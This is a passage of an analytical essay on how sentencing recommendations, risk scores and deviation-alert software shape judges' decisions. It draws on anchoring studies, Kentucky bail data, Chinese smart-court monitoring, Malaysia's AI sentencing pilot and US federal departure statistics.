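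Psychologists disagree about why such numbers influence people. One theory is that people start from the number and adjust too little, but Englich points out that this best explains the effect of absurd numbers that people have generated themselves. People have no need to adjust away from a sentencing demand that already seems acceptable. Another theory is that people take the number as a hint from someone who knows the case. That can't be the whole explanation, because numbers produced by dice and wheels also influence people.

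A third theory, selective accessibility, is that the comparison changes which facts come to mind. A judge who asks whether nine months is too low starts thinking of reasons nine months might be right, such as the eleven earlier thefts, and those reasons are still in mind when the judge sets the sentence. If this is correct, the anchor affects how the judge sees the case, so the judge cannot simply subtract it at the end. The theory would also help explain why, in other anchoring experiments that Englich cites, warning people about the effect did not reduce it.

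Anchoring is a well-established effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, note that when other researchers repeated classic psychology experiments, they found anchoring effects two to three times larger than in the originals. They are more sceptical about the courtroom experiments. Most of these made participants assess the anchor before passing sentence, which a judge who hears a heckler shout "five years" has no duty to do. In one earlier experiment, the effect disappeared without that step.

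This criticism has less force for a recommended sentence than for a heckler's remark. A judge who must by law consider a guideline range, and explain any departure from it, has to compare the range with the sentence the case seems to deserve. That comparison is close to the step that produced the effect in the laboratory.

Imhoff and Nickolaus also ran a more realistic test. They gave 475 advanced law students the file of a man who had found his partner kissing someone else in a bar and killed the other man with a blow from a bottle. The prosecution demanded either 8 years and 9 months or 12 years and 9 months, and the defence proposed either 2 years and 3 months or 6 years and 3 months. The students did not have to rate the demands first. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, and the order in which the sides spoke made no difference. This result does not support Englich's suggestion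 that defendants might do better if their lawyers spoke before the prosecutor.

The pattern of answers fitted better with some students following the prosecution's demand and others the defence's than with each student settling on a point between the two. If judges behave in the same way, placing a second number beside a recommended sentence would weaken the recommendation's average effect, but some judges would still follow it as closely as before.

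A prosecutor's demand, unlike a throw of the dice, may contain useful information about the case, and Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that a judge who moves towards it could be using evidence reasonably. Any study of real guidelines faces the same difficulty, because a judge who sentences within the range may simply agree with it. One way to distinguish influence from agreement is to find real cases in which the recommendation was wrong.

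### Wrong recommendations in Maryland

Bushway, Owens and Piehl's *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012) examines cases in Maryland in which the recommended sentence did not fit the recorded facts. Maryland's guidelines are advisory, and court professionals work out the recommendation on a worksheet, sometimes incorrectly. The mistakes appeared to be ordinary human error, unconnected with what the judge wanted, so they worked rather like an experiment. For example, one of two burglars with the same record and the same crime might get a lower recommendation because somebody misread a line of the form. If judges sentenced only on the facts, the mistake would not affect the sentence.

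Bushway and colleagues found that miscalculated recommendations affected sentences for drug and violent crimes. This is better evidence than the dice experiments that a number can influence judges, because these judges were sentencing real people. It is also harder to object that the judges were simply learning from the guideline, since a miscalculated figure is a poor guide to what the guideline's drafters thought the case deserved. The judges may still have trusted the figure because they assumed it was correct.

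In violent cases, however, judges seemed eager to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low but discounted one that was mistakenly high. Simple anchoring should pull sentences in both directions. One possible explanation for the asymmetry is that an official low figure protects a judge already inclined to be lenient. The asymmetry did not appear for property and drug offences, which are simpler and which judges see more often.

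These errors provide only limited evidence about ordinary cases. They were more common for rarer types of offence, where judges also have less experience to check a figure against, so the figure may well influence judges less in cases they see every week. The effect on time served also appears to have been small, because parole boards counteracted most of the guidelines' remaining influence.

### The Supreme Court on the force of advice

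In *Peugh v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court barred judges from applying a newer, harsher guideline to an older crime. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it, and the Court had to decide whether a change in advice can amount to such an increase. Marvin Peugh's range was 30–37 months under the guidelines in force when he committed his crimes. By his sentencing, a newer edition gave 70–87 months, and the judge imposed 70. One could argue that the new edition did not increase the punishment, since the guidelines were advisory and the judge could have imposed 70 months under either edition.

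Five of the nine justices sided with Peugh, relying partly on statistics from the Sentencing Commission. In a passage that Marquette Law School's *SCOTUS* quotes, the majority noted that since 2007 judges had sentenced outside the range without a request from the government in less than a fifth of cases, and that when a range moves up or down, sentences move with it. The majority also said the procedural rules were intended to make the guidelines "the lodestone of sentencing", and held that a higher range creates enough risk of a higher sentence to violate the constitutional rule.

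Marquette Law School sees a tension in the Court's approach. In *Booker*, judges could go on finding facts without a jury because the table was advisory. In *Peugh*, the same advisory table had enough force that a higher range counted as an increase in punishment. The two positions are compatible if "binding" has a legal meaning in the first case and a practical one in the second, but that distinction may matter little to a defendant whose sentence doubles because of facts found by a judge.

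The Commission's statistics are weaker evidence of how judges think than the Maryland study is. Ranges rise with the seriousness of the crime, so sentences would rise with them even if judges ignored them. Federal judges must also begin by calculating the range, and they know that an appeal court may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable. Peugh's 70 months was the bottom of the new range and almost twice the top of the old one, which suggests that the new edition mattered, but nobody can know what the judge would have imposed under the old edition.

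Similar doubts apply to a claim about the years after *Booker*. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes an article arguing that the change from mandatory to advisory guidelines had "little to no impact" on the average federal sentence, primarily because of anchoring. Anchoring could explain a steady average, but so could judges being largely content with the ranges, or some judges becoming harsher while others became more lenient.

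### Who takes the blame: bail in Kentucky

A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright (2025) argues in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation changes the judge's incentives by shifting some of the blame for a visible mistake onto whoever issued the recommendation.

Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve yes-or-no questions in the risk score the state used for these decisions. Another pending case adds seven points. An earlier misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a settled local address add two points each. A defendant with all four has 13 points, the top of the moderate band,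 which runs from 6 to 13. An earlier felony conviction would add one point and move that defendant into the high band. A court officer telephoned the judge within a day of booking and could mention the band, but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

On June 8, 2011, a new state law added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges had previously set no money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. The legislature chose 14, asking judges to accept much more risk than they had before.

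This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, which is rarely possible because tools usually introduce both at once. Kentucky judges already had access to the prediction before the recommendation was added. If a recommendation matters only because it conveys the defendant's risk, adding one should not have changed the judges' decisions.

Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. Under the same law, police were to stop making arrests for some minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases steady. Judges treated high-risk defendants much as before. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, the share of decisions without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent.

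That 50 percent is an upper bound on the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk band, which had previously been optional. Some judges who had never asked about it now learned that a defendant was low-risk, and that alone could have persuaded them to be lenient.

To better estimate the effect of the recommendation itself, Albright compared defendants just below the 14-point cut-off with those just above it. The two groups had nearly the same predicted risk, but judges received a recommendation only for the group below the cut-off. After the law took effect, that group was 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because defendants above the cut-off more often had felony convictions. The gap therefore grew by 6.2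 percentage points. Since only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off got a lenient decision, this is an increase of nearly 40 percent.

This figure still includes the effect of judges who heard the risk band for the first time. To estimate how many there were, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient decisions at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If all judges react to a label in the same way once they hear it, they were already using the labels in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

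The estimate therefore has to exclude the contribution of the remaining fifth of cases. At the upper cut-off, the difference between "moderate" and "high" could account for at most 8.1 points (the old gap of 6.5 divided by 0.8). Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.6, from 6.2 leaves 4.6. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 percent, for defendants near the cut-off.

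The calculation is ingenious, but it uses less than three months of data from before the law, and the estimates for that period are noisy. Albright's simpler check is more persuasive. It covers people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk points. A judge could tell from the telephone call that such a person had no record, so the label "low risk" gave the judge no new information. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

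### Blame or obedience

The Kentucky results show that the recommendation had an effect beyond the information it carried. Albright did not measure blame, so the results do not show directly that blame was the reason. The evidence that it was is anecdotal. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, there were calls to remove the district attorney after a defendant killed someone while out on low bail that was out of line with a risk assessment.

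The wording of the Kentucky law offers another explanation. Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* gives the text, under which a court "shall order" release without money up front if the defendant poses a low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial and is not likely to endanger others. The judge makes these findings and can disagree with the score, but a judge who accepts that the defendant is low-risk is legally required to order release. In sentencing-guideline terms, this is closer to a presumptive rule than to advice, and some judges may have changed their decisions simply to comply with the statute.

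The law required little explanation in most cases. Albright reports that a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk". For some drug charges, however, the same 2011 Act required a written order with reasons when a judge refused release (Justia, 2011). A later version of the bail law, in FindLaw's *Pretrial release and bail options*, also requires a written order when a judge denies release under its rule on earning credit towards bail for time in jail. A bill before the Kentucky Legislature (2015) proposed requiring written findings with reasons specific to the defendant. Having to say a few words would do little to deter a judge from overriding the recommendation, so the duty to give reasons probably explains little of what happened in 2011.

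Judges also often refused the recommendation. The 15-point increase, from 31 to 46 percent, still left about half of the defendants whom the law recommended for release without money bail without such a release. Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine* that the tool did not increase the overall number of releases. That need not contradict Albright, who counted the conditions judges set rather than the people who left jail, because some defendants can pay money bail. Kentucky's recommendation clearly influenced judges, but calling it "de facto binding" would overstate its effect.

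### How a shift in blame changes a decision

A simplified version of Albright's model, with illustrative numbers, shows how blame could work. Suppose a visible mistake burdens the judge with 100 units of criticism and worry, and detaining a defendant carries a burden of 20. The judge releases the defendant when the risk of a mistake multiplied by 100 is less than 20, that is, when the risk is below 20 percent.

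A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame, so suppose the loss from a mistake falls to 80. The threshold becomes 20 divided by 80, or 25 percent. If the recommendation is to detain, a judge who releases anyway has ignored a warning, so the loss might rise to 120 and the threshold would fall to about 17 percent. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 22 percent in all three situations would therefore release the defendant only with a recommendation to release.

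| Recommendation | Cost to the judge of a visible mistake | Judge releases if the risk is below | Defendant with a 22 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 percent | Detained |
| Release | 80 | 25 percent | Released |
| Detain | 120 | About 17 percent | Detained |

In this example, the recommendation changes the outcome only for defendants with risks between about 17 and 25 percent. A judge would release someone with a 5 percent risk and detain someone with a 60 percent risk whatever the tool recommended. The overall effect of the recommendations therefore depends on how many defendants fall near the judge's threshold.

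The model also implies that blame should matter most to judges who can lose their jobs over one bad release. A judge facing an election has more to gain from being able to point to an official recommendation than a federal judge with life tenure. If federal judges followed recommendations as closely as elected judges do, anchoring or appellate review would be a more likely cause than fear of blame.

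The Maryland findings fit only half of the model. Judges who accepted mistakenly low recommendations for violent crimes may have welcomed the protection from blame, because leniency in those cases attracts the most criticism. Under the model, mistakenly high recommendations should also have raised sentences by making leniency riskier, but judges largely discounted them. Perhaps they or the defence lawyers noticed the errors. Albright also cites research on US immigration detention that is consistent with the model. Release rates fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from a risk tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

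A number can anchor a judge wherever it comes from, as the computer science student's demands did. But blame shifts only if the public accepts that someone else shares responsibility, and a chatbot cannot take responsibility as a legislature can. A judge who defended an unpopular sentence by saying that a chatbot had proposed it would probably attract more criticism. An unofficial tool might therefore influence the length of a sentence without protecting the judge from blame.

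### Following as the quicker choice

Following a recommendation can also save work for a judge with a heavy caseload, who then need not work out an alternative and defend it. Suppose a judge has 60 short hearings in a day and each departure takes five extra minutes. Departing in one case out of five would add an hour to the day. Court managers who count departures can add to this burden.

Kentucky judges work under time pressure, setting bail in minutes over the telephone. They needed only a few words to override the recommendation, so the work they saved by following it cannot explain much of the change. Time pressure may still have mattered by leaving judges little chance to form their own view. None of the studies above isolates this effect. A direct test would compare how often the same judges depart from recommendations on busy and quiet days.

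Writers on automation often warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary information. Pruss objects that researchers who study risk tools tend to assume such uncritical reliance "with no empirical basis". She studied a tool that judges hardly used.

### A tool that judges ignored

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start consulting the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. The state legislature had ordered such a tool in 2010, and it took nearly a decade to develop. Its makers hoped it would help judges find people suited to sentences other than prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a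 non-thing", and some did not know their courts were supposed to be using it.

Distrust of algorithms was not the main reason judges dismissed the tool. Some worried about racial bias or about losing sight of the individual defendant, and one told Pruss, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk assessment dismissed the tool too, and most of the judges she interviewed wanted more data at sentencing. More than half wanted more useful information, such as which programmes work best for people who use drugs.

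After years of public hearings and pressure from activists, lawyers and academics, the state's sentencing commission removed most of the tool's content before it reached the courts. The final version did not show judges the risk scores. It only encouraged them to get "additional information" about defendants with low or high scores, usually by ordering a background report. In some counties these reports contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk assessment.

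This tool therefore lacked most of the features that lead judges to follow advice elsewhere. It proposed no sentence, so judges had no number to anchor on. It offered little protection from blame, because a judge who released someone dangerous could hardly defend the decision by citing a suggestion to order a report. Following it also took more effort than ignoring it. A report could take 60 days, and one judge refused to keep defendants in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". In Kentucky, by contrast, the recommendation named an outcome, came from the legislature and was part of the telephone call in which the judge made the decision.

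Judges who say in interviews that a tool is useless may be wrong about its influence on them. Most of the junior lawyers who threw dice said that the result was irrelevant to their sentences, but it affected those sentences anyway. The Pennsylvania judges' account is easier to believe because the commission's own early data analysis also found that the tool had no impact. The same answers would deserve much less trust from judges who had seen a proposed number of months.

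## How courts that monitor departures turn advice into a rule

Anchoring and fear of blame can pull a judge towards a recommendation even if nobody monitors departures. A court can add stronger pressure by recording departures and reporting them to the people who decide on the judge's promotion. In China, the main example, software can compare a draft judgment with earlier judgments in similar cases and warn a senior judge if the difference is large. A judge who expects the head of the division to question an unusual sentence may choose a more typical one.

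### From a search for similar cases to an alert

Chinese judges used to take many decisions to their court's leaders for approval before announcing them. Reforms that began in 2013 gave more of the power to decide cases to the judges who hear them, and court presidents and division heads could no longer rely on oral reports to know what their judges were doing. In *被敞视的法官* ("The Watched Judge"), Fan (2024) describes how software gave these leaders another way to supervise judges.

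According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court requires judges to search for similar and related cases before they decide. Fan reports that by the end of 2021, the systems of 3,256 courts could send judges similar cases automatically, and those of 3,191 could help write a report on the search. These figures cover what the software could do, which may differ from how judges used it.

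Other programs propose a sentence. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, courts use the 206 System to analyse facts, check evidence and suggest a sentencing range, and prosecutors use Xiao Baogong to prepare the sentences they recommend. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports data from Shanghai's prosecution service, in which judges accepted 75.8 percent of recommendations made with AI support and 65.6 percent of the others. Prosecutors may have used the software more in simple cases, so the gap is weak evidence that the software persuaded judges. The researchers also found that prosecutors had great difficulty departing from the software's figure once they had seen it. A judge may therefore receive the program's figure presented as the prosecutor's own considered request.

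The Diplomat (2019) described an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying to develop, mainly to check sentences in criminal cases. If a draft judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the system would automatically notify the judge's superiors. Fan describes the same mechanism and quotes a Supreme People's Court policy that calls for smart monitoring of deviations in the process and result of a trial.

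A person then decides how to respond to the warning. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, each court can choose which kinds of cases the system flags, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*. The warning goes to a higher-ranked court, where someone assesses the case and, if it needs more supervision, uses the same platform to guide the lower court. Elsewhere the reviewer may be the division head or court president, who can also refer a difficult case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee.

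The last step is the judge's own performance assessment. Fan reports that the results affect a judge's grade, bonus and awards, and even whether the judge keeps a post with the power to decide cases. Because the scoring gives more weight to what courts can count, a purely self-interested judge does best by using little discretion and meeting the formal standard.

Fan compares this arrangement to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could see every prisoner but no prisoner could tell when the guard was looking. Chinese officials call one version "silent" management, in which the system stays out of sight until a judge breaks a preset standard or comes close. This makes the effect of alerts hard to measure, because very few alerts in a court could mean either that nobody enforces the system or that judges have learned to avoid triggering it.

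The Supreme People's Court also issued a policy on AI in December 2022, which the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes as the principal guidance. It reaffirms that AI does not replace judicial discretion. That limits what the software may decide, but it gives a judge little protection from the court president who reads the software's warning. The Supreme People's Court's 2020 policy on judicial responsibility, *关于深化司法责任制综合配套改革的实施意见*, begins with the Communist Party's absolute leadership over the courts. Fan reports that it also calls for case-handling platforms to prompt judges, record what they do and let others trace and supervise it later.

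### The case for watching outliers

Sentencing in China varies widely between judges and regions, a problem that Shi, a legal scholar who studies AI in Chinese sentencing, calls "a chronic and stubborn disease". The court technology report *中国法院信息化发展报告(No.1·2017)* (2017) argues that warnings help judges treat like cases alike, because each judge can know only a limited number of cases. Papagianneas and Junius note in *Fairness and justice through automation in China’s smart courts* that officials present the whole programme as a way to make justice fairer.

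Monitoring could also expose corruption. Papagianneas (2023) writes in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that local political and economic interests long influenced Chinese courts and that many corruption scandals followed. If a judge takes a bribe to give a factory owner two years where others get six, a comparison with similar cases may reveal it. But it would also reveal a judge who gave two years for a good reason and refused to change the sentence under pressure. Papagianneas argues that supervision lets the party-state intervene in cases that touch its interests, while ordinary cases follow ordinary law. Whether an alert reduces improper influence therefore depends on who receives it.

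The best figures on how much sentences depend on the judge come from Wu (2021), *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), which analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and causing traffic accidents. Differences between judges explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern. A few were far from it, and even fewer were far from it for several offences.

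A judge's share of 5 to 11 percent is substantial if the figures are shares of variance, as such figures usually are. Suppose that sentences for an offence have a standard deviation of 12 months, so they typically fall about a year above or below the average. The part due to the judge then has a standard deviation of between 2.7 months (√0.05 × 12) and 4 months (√0.11 × 12). A defendant assigned a judge one standard deviation more severe than average would serve about five to eight months longer for the same crime than one assigned a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average.

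Wu would leave judges near the collective pattern alone and correct those far from it, especially those who stand out for several offences. Identifying those judges requires many cases per judge, whereas an alert about a single draft rests on much less evidence. Suppose a judge's own severity typically shifts a sentence by 4 months, and facts missing from the database shift it by 6. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the judge's severity accounts for 16 / (16 + 36), or 31 percent, of the variance in the gap between the draft and the prediction. Across 100 cases, the effects of the missing facts largely cancel out. The variance they add to the average gap falls from 36 to 0.36, and the judge's share rises to 98 percent.

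With these numbers, a record of a hundred sentences identifies unusual judges better than an alert on one draft, which mostly picks out unusual cases. The record is still misleading if cases are not assigned at random, since a judge who gets the worst robberies will look severe. But it suits the officials' stated purpose much better than the alert does, and it doesn't require anyone to intervene before judgment.

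Any model of past sentences also has the problem that the usual sentence may be wrong. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a case in which a human judge would give eight months but an unbiased sentence would be six. If most judges share the bias, a deviation alert will go off for the judge who gives six months. Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Same Case, Same Judgment'"), argues that no two cases are ever fully the same. On his view, different sentences in similar cases can be justified as long as each is proportionate to the crime. A sentence's distance from the average cannot establish whether it is proportionate.

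### How firmly courts enforce the alerts

In 2022, the journalist Chen quoted the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre in the *South China Morning Post* as saying that the system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". Official accounts like this make the system sound complete, but connecting it to every judge's desk does not mean that an alert is enforced on every sentence.

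Papagianneas studied the Yibin supervision platform and another in Jiangxi province using reports that court officials wrote for other officials. The judiciary had chosen both platforms as models, and several provinces have built similar ones. He says he did not examine how judges use the systems. His study is therefore good evidence of what the courts want the software to do, but it contains hardly any evidence of what happens when a judge ignores a warning. Fan notes that local courts have moved at different speeds, and his argument about pressure on judges rests mainly on policy documents and the incentives they create.

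Since 2023 the court hierarchy has grown stronger. Fan (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Logic of Trial Management"), describes a campaign to modernise court management through quality indicators and senior review of judgments before they are issued (阅核制). He warns that this may undercut the earlier reform meant to make the judge who hears a case responsible for deciding it, and may reduce the trial to a formality. Fan (2025), in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* ("How and Why Court Leaders Supervise Trials"), finds that supervision also lets leaders divide the court's performance targets among its judges and tie the handling of cases to personnel management.

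This makes the software's effect hard to isolate. A judge whose superior reads the draft and whose bonus depends on the indicators has reason to conform even without an alert. The software lets the superior find unusual drafts faster and leaves a record that can count against the judge later.

More recent accounts suggest that the pressure is changing how judges reason. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026) reports that deviation alerts discourage nuanced reasoning, and describes judges who start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to justify it. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A Substantive Approach to Standardising Sentencing in the Age of AI"), is more tentative, worrying that technical assistance may turn into technical control. Both concerns fit the incentives Fan describes. Testing them properly would require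 comparing drafts from before and after an alert, and the courts hold those drafts.

### Malaysia: a recommendation without an alert

Malaysia began piloting its sentencing model in the courts of Sabah and Sarawak in February 2020, for drug possession and rape cases, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). The published accounts describe the recommendation going to the judge or magistrate in the case and do not mention a warning to superiors.

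The first two defendants had pleaded guilty to drug offences before a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu (SoyaCincau, 2020). The magistrate entered each defendant's age, occupation, marital status and previous convictions and the weight of the drug into the program (SAYS: *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders*). How the program combined these facts was not public, so Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, had to hypothesise about its components from what the magistrate disclosed in her judgment. They discussed two standard statistical methods, linear and logistic regression.

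One of the two defendants was Denis Modili, who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The program recommended 10 months in prison. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the magistrate gave him 12 months to send a clear message to other would-be offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation. A report in the AI Incident Database says his lawyer, Hamid Ismail, had objected that using AI breached the Federal Constitution and that the court should consider only the material before it. The objection is closest to the guarantees in Article 5, under which the state may take away liberty only in accordance with law, and Article 8, on equality before the law. None of the decisions in the institute's account, which runs to July 2026, settles the constitutional question.

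Judges in the pilot followed the recommendation in a third of cases, according to an analysis by the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, cited by Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022). MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that some judges went lower because of mitigating factors and others went higher because they thought the proposed sentence would not deter. These departures are good evidence that the tool was not binding in practice, but they do not rule out anchoring. A magistrate who would have given 16 months might see a recommendation of 10 and give 12, departing from the recommendation while still moving towards it.

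In July 2021 the judiciary announced that magistrates' and sessions courts in Peninsular Malaysia would start using the system in phases. Its recommendations there were still based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, so a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur might have good reason to reject them as reflecting another region's sentencing practices. In one Kuala Lumpur case that year, the system recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for causing hurt, and the court imposed 1,800 ringgit.

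In a 2025 case, by contrast, a defendant with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine received the recommended 10 months and argued on appeal that the sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. This is an ordinary reason to uphold a sentence, and it gives the recommendation no special weight.

The contrast between Malaysia and China is only weak evidence that monitoring matters more than the recommendation, because the two court systems differ in many other ways and there is no comparable figure for how often Chinese judges follow their software. The Malaysian figure also comes from an early pilot. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) describes a study of how Malaysian judges and magistrates view the tool. The lead researcher says the study is meant to fill a significant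 gap in knowledge.

### When monitoring breaches internal independence

Internal independence is a judge's freedom from pressure by other judges and court managers. The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, an international code from 2002, require judges to be independent of judicial colleagues in decisions they must make alone. The Consultative Council of European Judges' *CCJE Opinion No. 26 (2023)* applies the idea to technology. It states that only judges may decide cases, "explicitly and implicitly", and warns that technological support can become the "de facto decision". The consultative council advises the Council of Europe, so its opinion has no force in China or Malaysia, but it helps distinguish acceptable from harmful monitoring.

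Sentencing information is easiest to defend when it goes only to the judge. Cai (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Sentencing Information Systems Abroad and a Plan for China"), describes databases in countries including Canada, Japan and Israel that let judges look up the range of sentences in similar cases and the factors behind them. A judge can learn from these databases that a proposed sentence is unusual without anyone else having to know. The European judges accept tools that help judges check their own conclusions.

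They do see a danger in showing judges what most of their colleagues do, because the trend reinforces itself as more judges follow it. An alert can make this worse. Suppose the system flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the average, and the standard deviation is 3 months. Judges can then go up to 6 months above or below the average without being flagged. If they avoid the edges of that range and the standard deviation falls to 2.5 months, the limit shrinks to 5 months, although neither the law nor the crimes have changed.

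Publishing statistics by court rather than by judge puts less pressure on individual judges, provided the court is large. In a court with two sentencing judges of equal caseload, anyone who knows one judge's average can work out the other's from the court's figure. Court managers can also pass the pressure down. If a court president is assessed on the court's figures and, as Fan describes, divides the targets among the judges, each judge has a target to meet.

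Scores used in promotion breach the standard if they measure how close a judge's sentences are to a recommendation or an average. The Consultative Council of European Judges warns that managers could use efficiency targets to criticise judges improperly. A target for the sentence itself is worse because it affects the decision, not just its speed, and gives the judge a personal stake in how long someone else is imprisoned. Appeals also put pressure on judges, but an appeal court hears both sides, usually gives public reasons and changes the sentence by an order that everyone can see. A division head who reads an alert and speaks to the judge does none of this, and the defendant may never learn why the sentence rose from four years to six.

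In *Building technology for the Judiciary* (2026), a text prepared for adoption in June 2026, the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (ENCJ) argues that judges can keep their internal and external independence only if the judiciary fully controls the data it produces. Such control would protect judges well against a justice ministry but poorly against court presidents, who belong to the judiciary and, in China, receive the alerts.

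### France's ban on profiling judges

France has tried to stop such comparisons by law. A justice reform of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their actual or supposed professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison. The ban protects judges from companies that would sell litigants forecasts of how a particular judge will rule, and from public rankings that could make a judge afraid to look lenient. The Consultative Council of European Judges takes the narrower position that nobody should use technology to predict an individual judge's decisions.

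The objection is that the ban also hides disparity from the public. Wu had to compare judges with one another to estimate how much the choice of judge matters in Beijing. A French researcher who did the same with named judgments might commit an offence even without publishing any names. In the United States such work is routine. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers federal judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017, and TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* treats the judge's identity as a third influence on sentencing, besides the law and the facts.

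An embarrassing statistic can do more harm to an elected judge, or to a French judge hoping for promotion, than to an American federal judge. That supports limiting what employers and voters can do with the figures, or replacing names with codes, both of which are milder than banning the comparison. The French rule is also aimed mainly at outsiders who reuse published judgments. A court president with access to the internal files can still see which judges depart from the norm, but a defendant's lawyer may not be allowed to compile statistics to show that one courtroom is unusually harsh.

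## How often judges depart, and whether departing helps

The United States publishes the kind of figures that French law restricts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 federal sentences from fiscal 2025, the last full year before the Commission abolished departures as a separate step. The share of those sentences that followed the guidelines depends on how "following" is defined.

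| What counts as following the guidelines | Share of federal sentences, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|
| A sentence inside the range | 51.5 percent |
| A sentence inside the range, or outside it for a reason listed in the Guidelines Manual | 68.8 percent |
| A sentence inside the range, or below it with the prosecution's support | 76.6 percent |

The middle figure comes from the way the U.S. Sentencing Commission used to group its statistics, which separated sentences "under the Guidelines Manual" from variances. This grouping could put identical sentences in different categories. Suppose two judges each give 18 months to a robber whose range is 24–30 months. One cites a departure reason from the manual, and the other cites only the general aims of sentencing. The first sentence counted as applying the manual and the second as a variance. The distinction lost its purpose when the departure step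 was removed, and the Commission's quarterly figures for fiscal 2026 use new categories.

The bottom row is a better measure of how judges use their own freedom, because it excludes the lower sentences that prosecutors proposed or accepted. In the other 23.4 percent of cases, federal judges went below the range without the prosecution's support (18.6 percent) much more often than they went above it (4.8 percent).

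The share of sentences inside the range can change without any change in how judges treat each kind of case. That share rose from 45.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 51.5 percent in fiscal 2025. Immigration cases made up 38 percent of the 2025 total, and judges stayed inside the range in 70 percent of them, compared with 40 percent of all other cases. If immigration cases had grown from 20 to 38 percent of the total while judges treated each kind of case as they did in 2025, the overall rate would have risen from about 46 percent to 51.5 percent. The rate also varies among the other named types of crime, from 23 percent for bribery and corruption to 88 percent for drug possession.

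Comparing countries is even harder. In England and Wales, the duty to follow a guideline only requires a sentence within the range for the whole offence, so a judge who gives a minor case the sentence meant for a serious one may still be complying. The compliance rate would therefore be high even if English judges disagreed a great deal, and comparing it with the American 51.5 percent would be misleading.

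### Virginia's risk scores at sentencing

A departure rate also doesn't show whether the judges were right to depart. Virginia provides some evidence on this. In the early 2000s, it added a risk score to its advisory guidelines for people convicted of non-violent felonies such as drug offences, theft and fraud. The score predicts whether someone will have a new felony conviction within three years of release. The guidelines recommended diversion, a punishment other than jail or prison, for people with low scores, but judges could refuse it.

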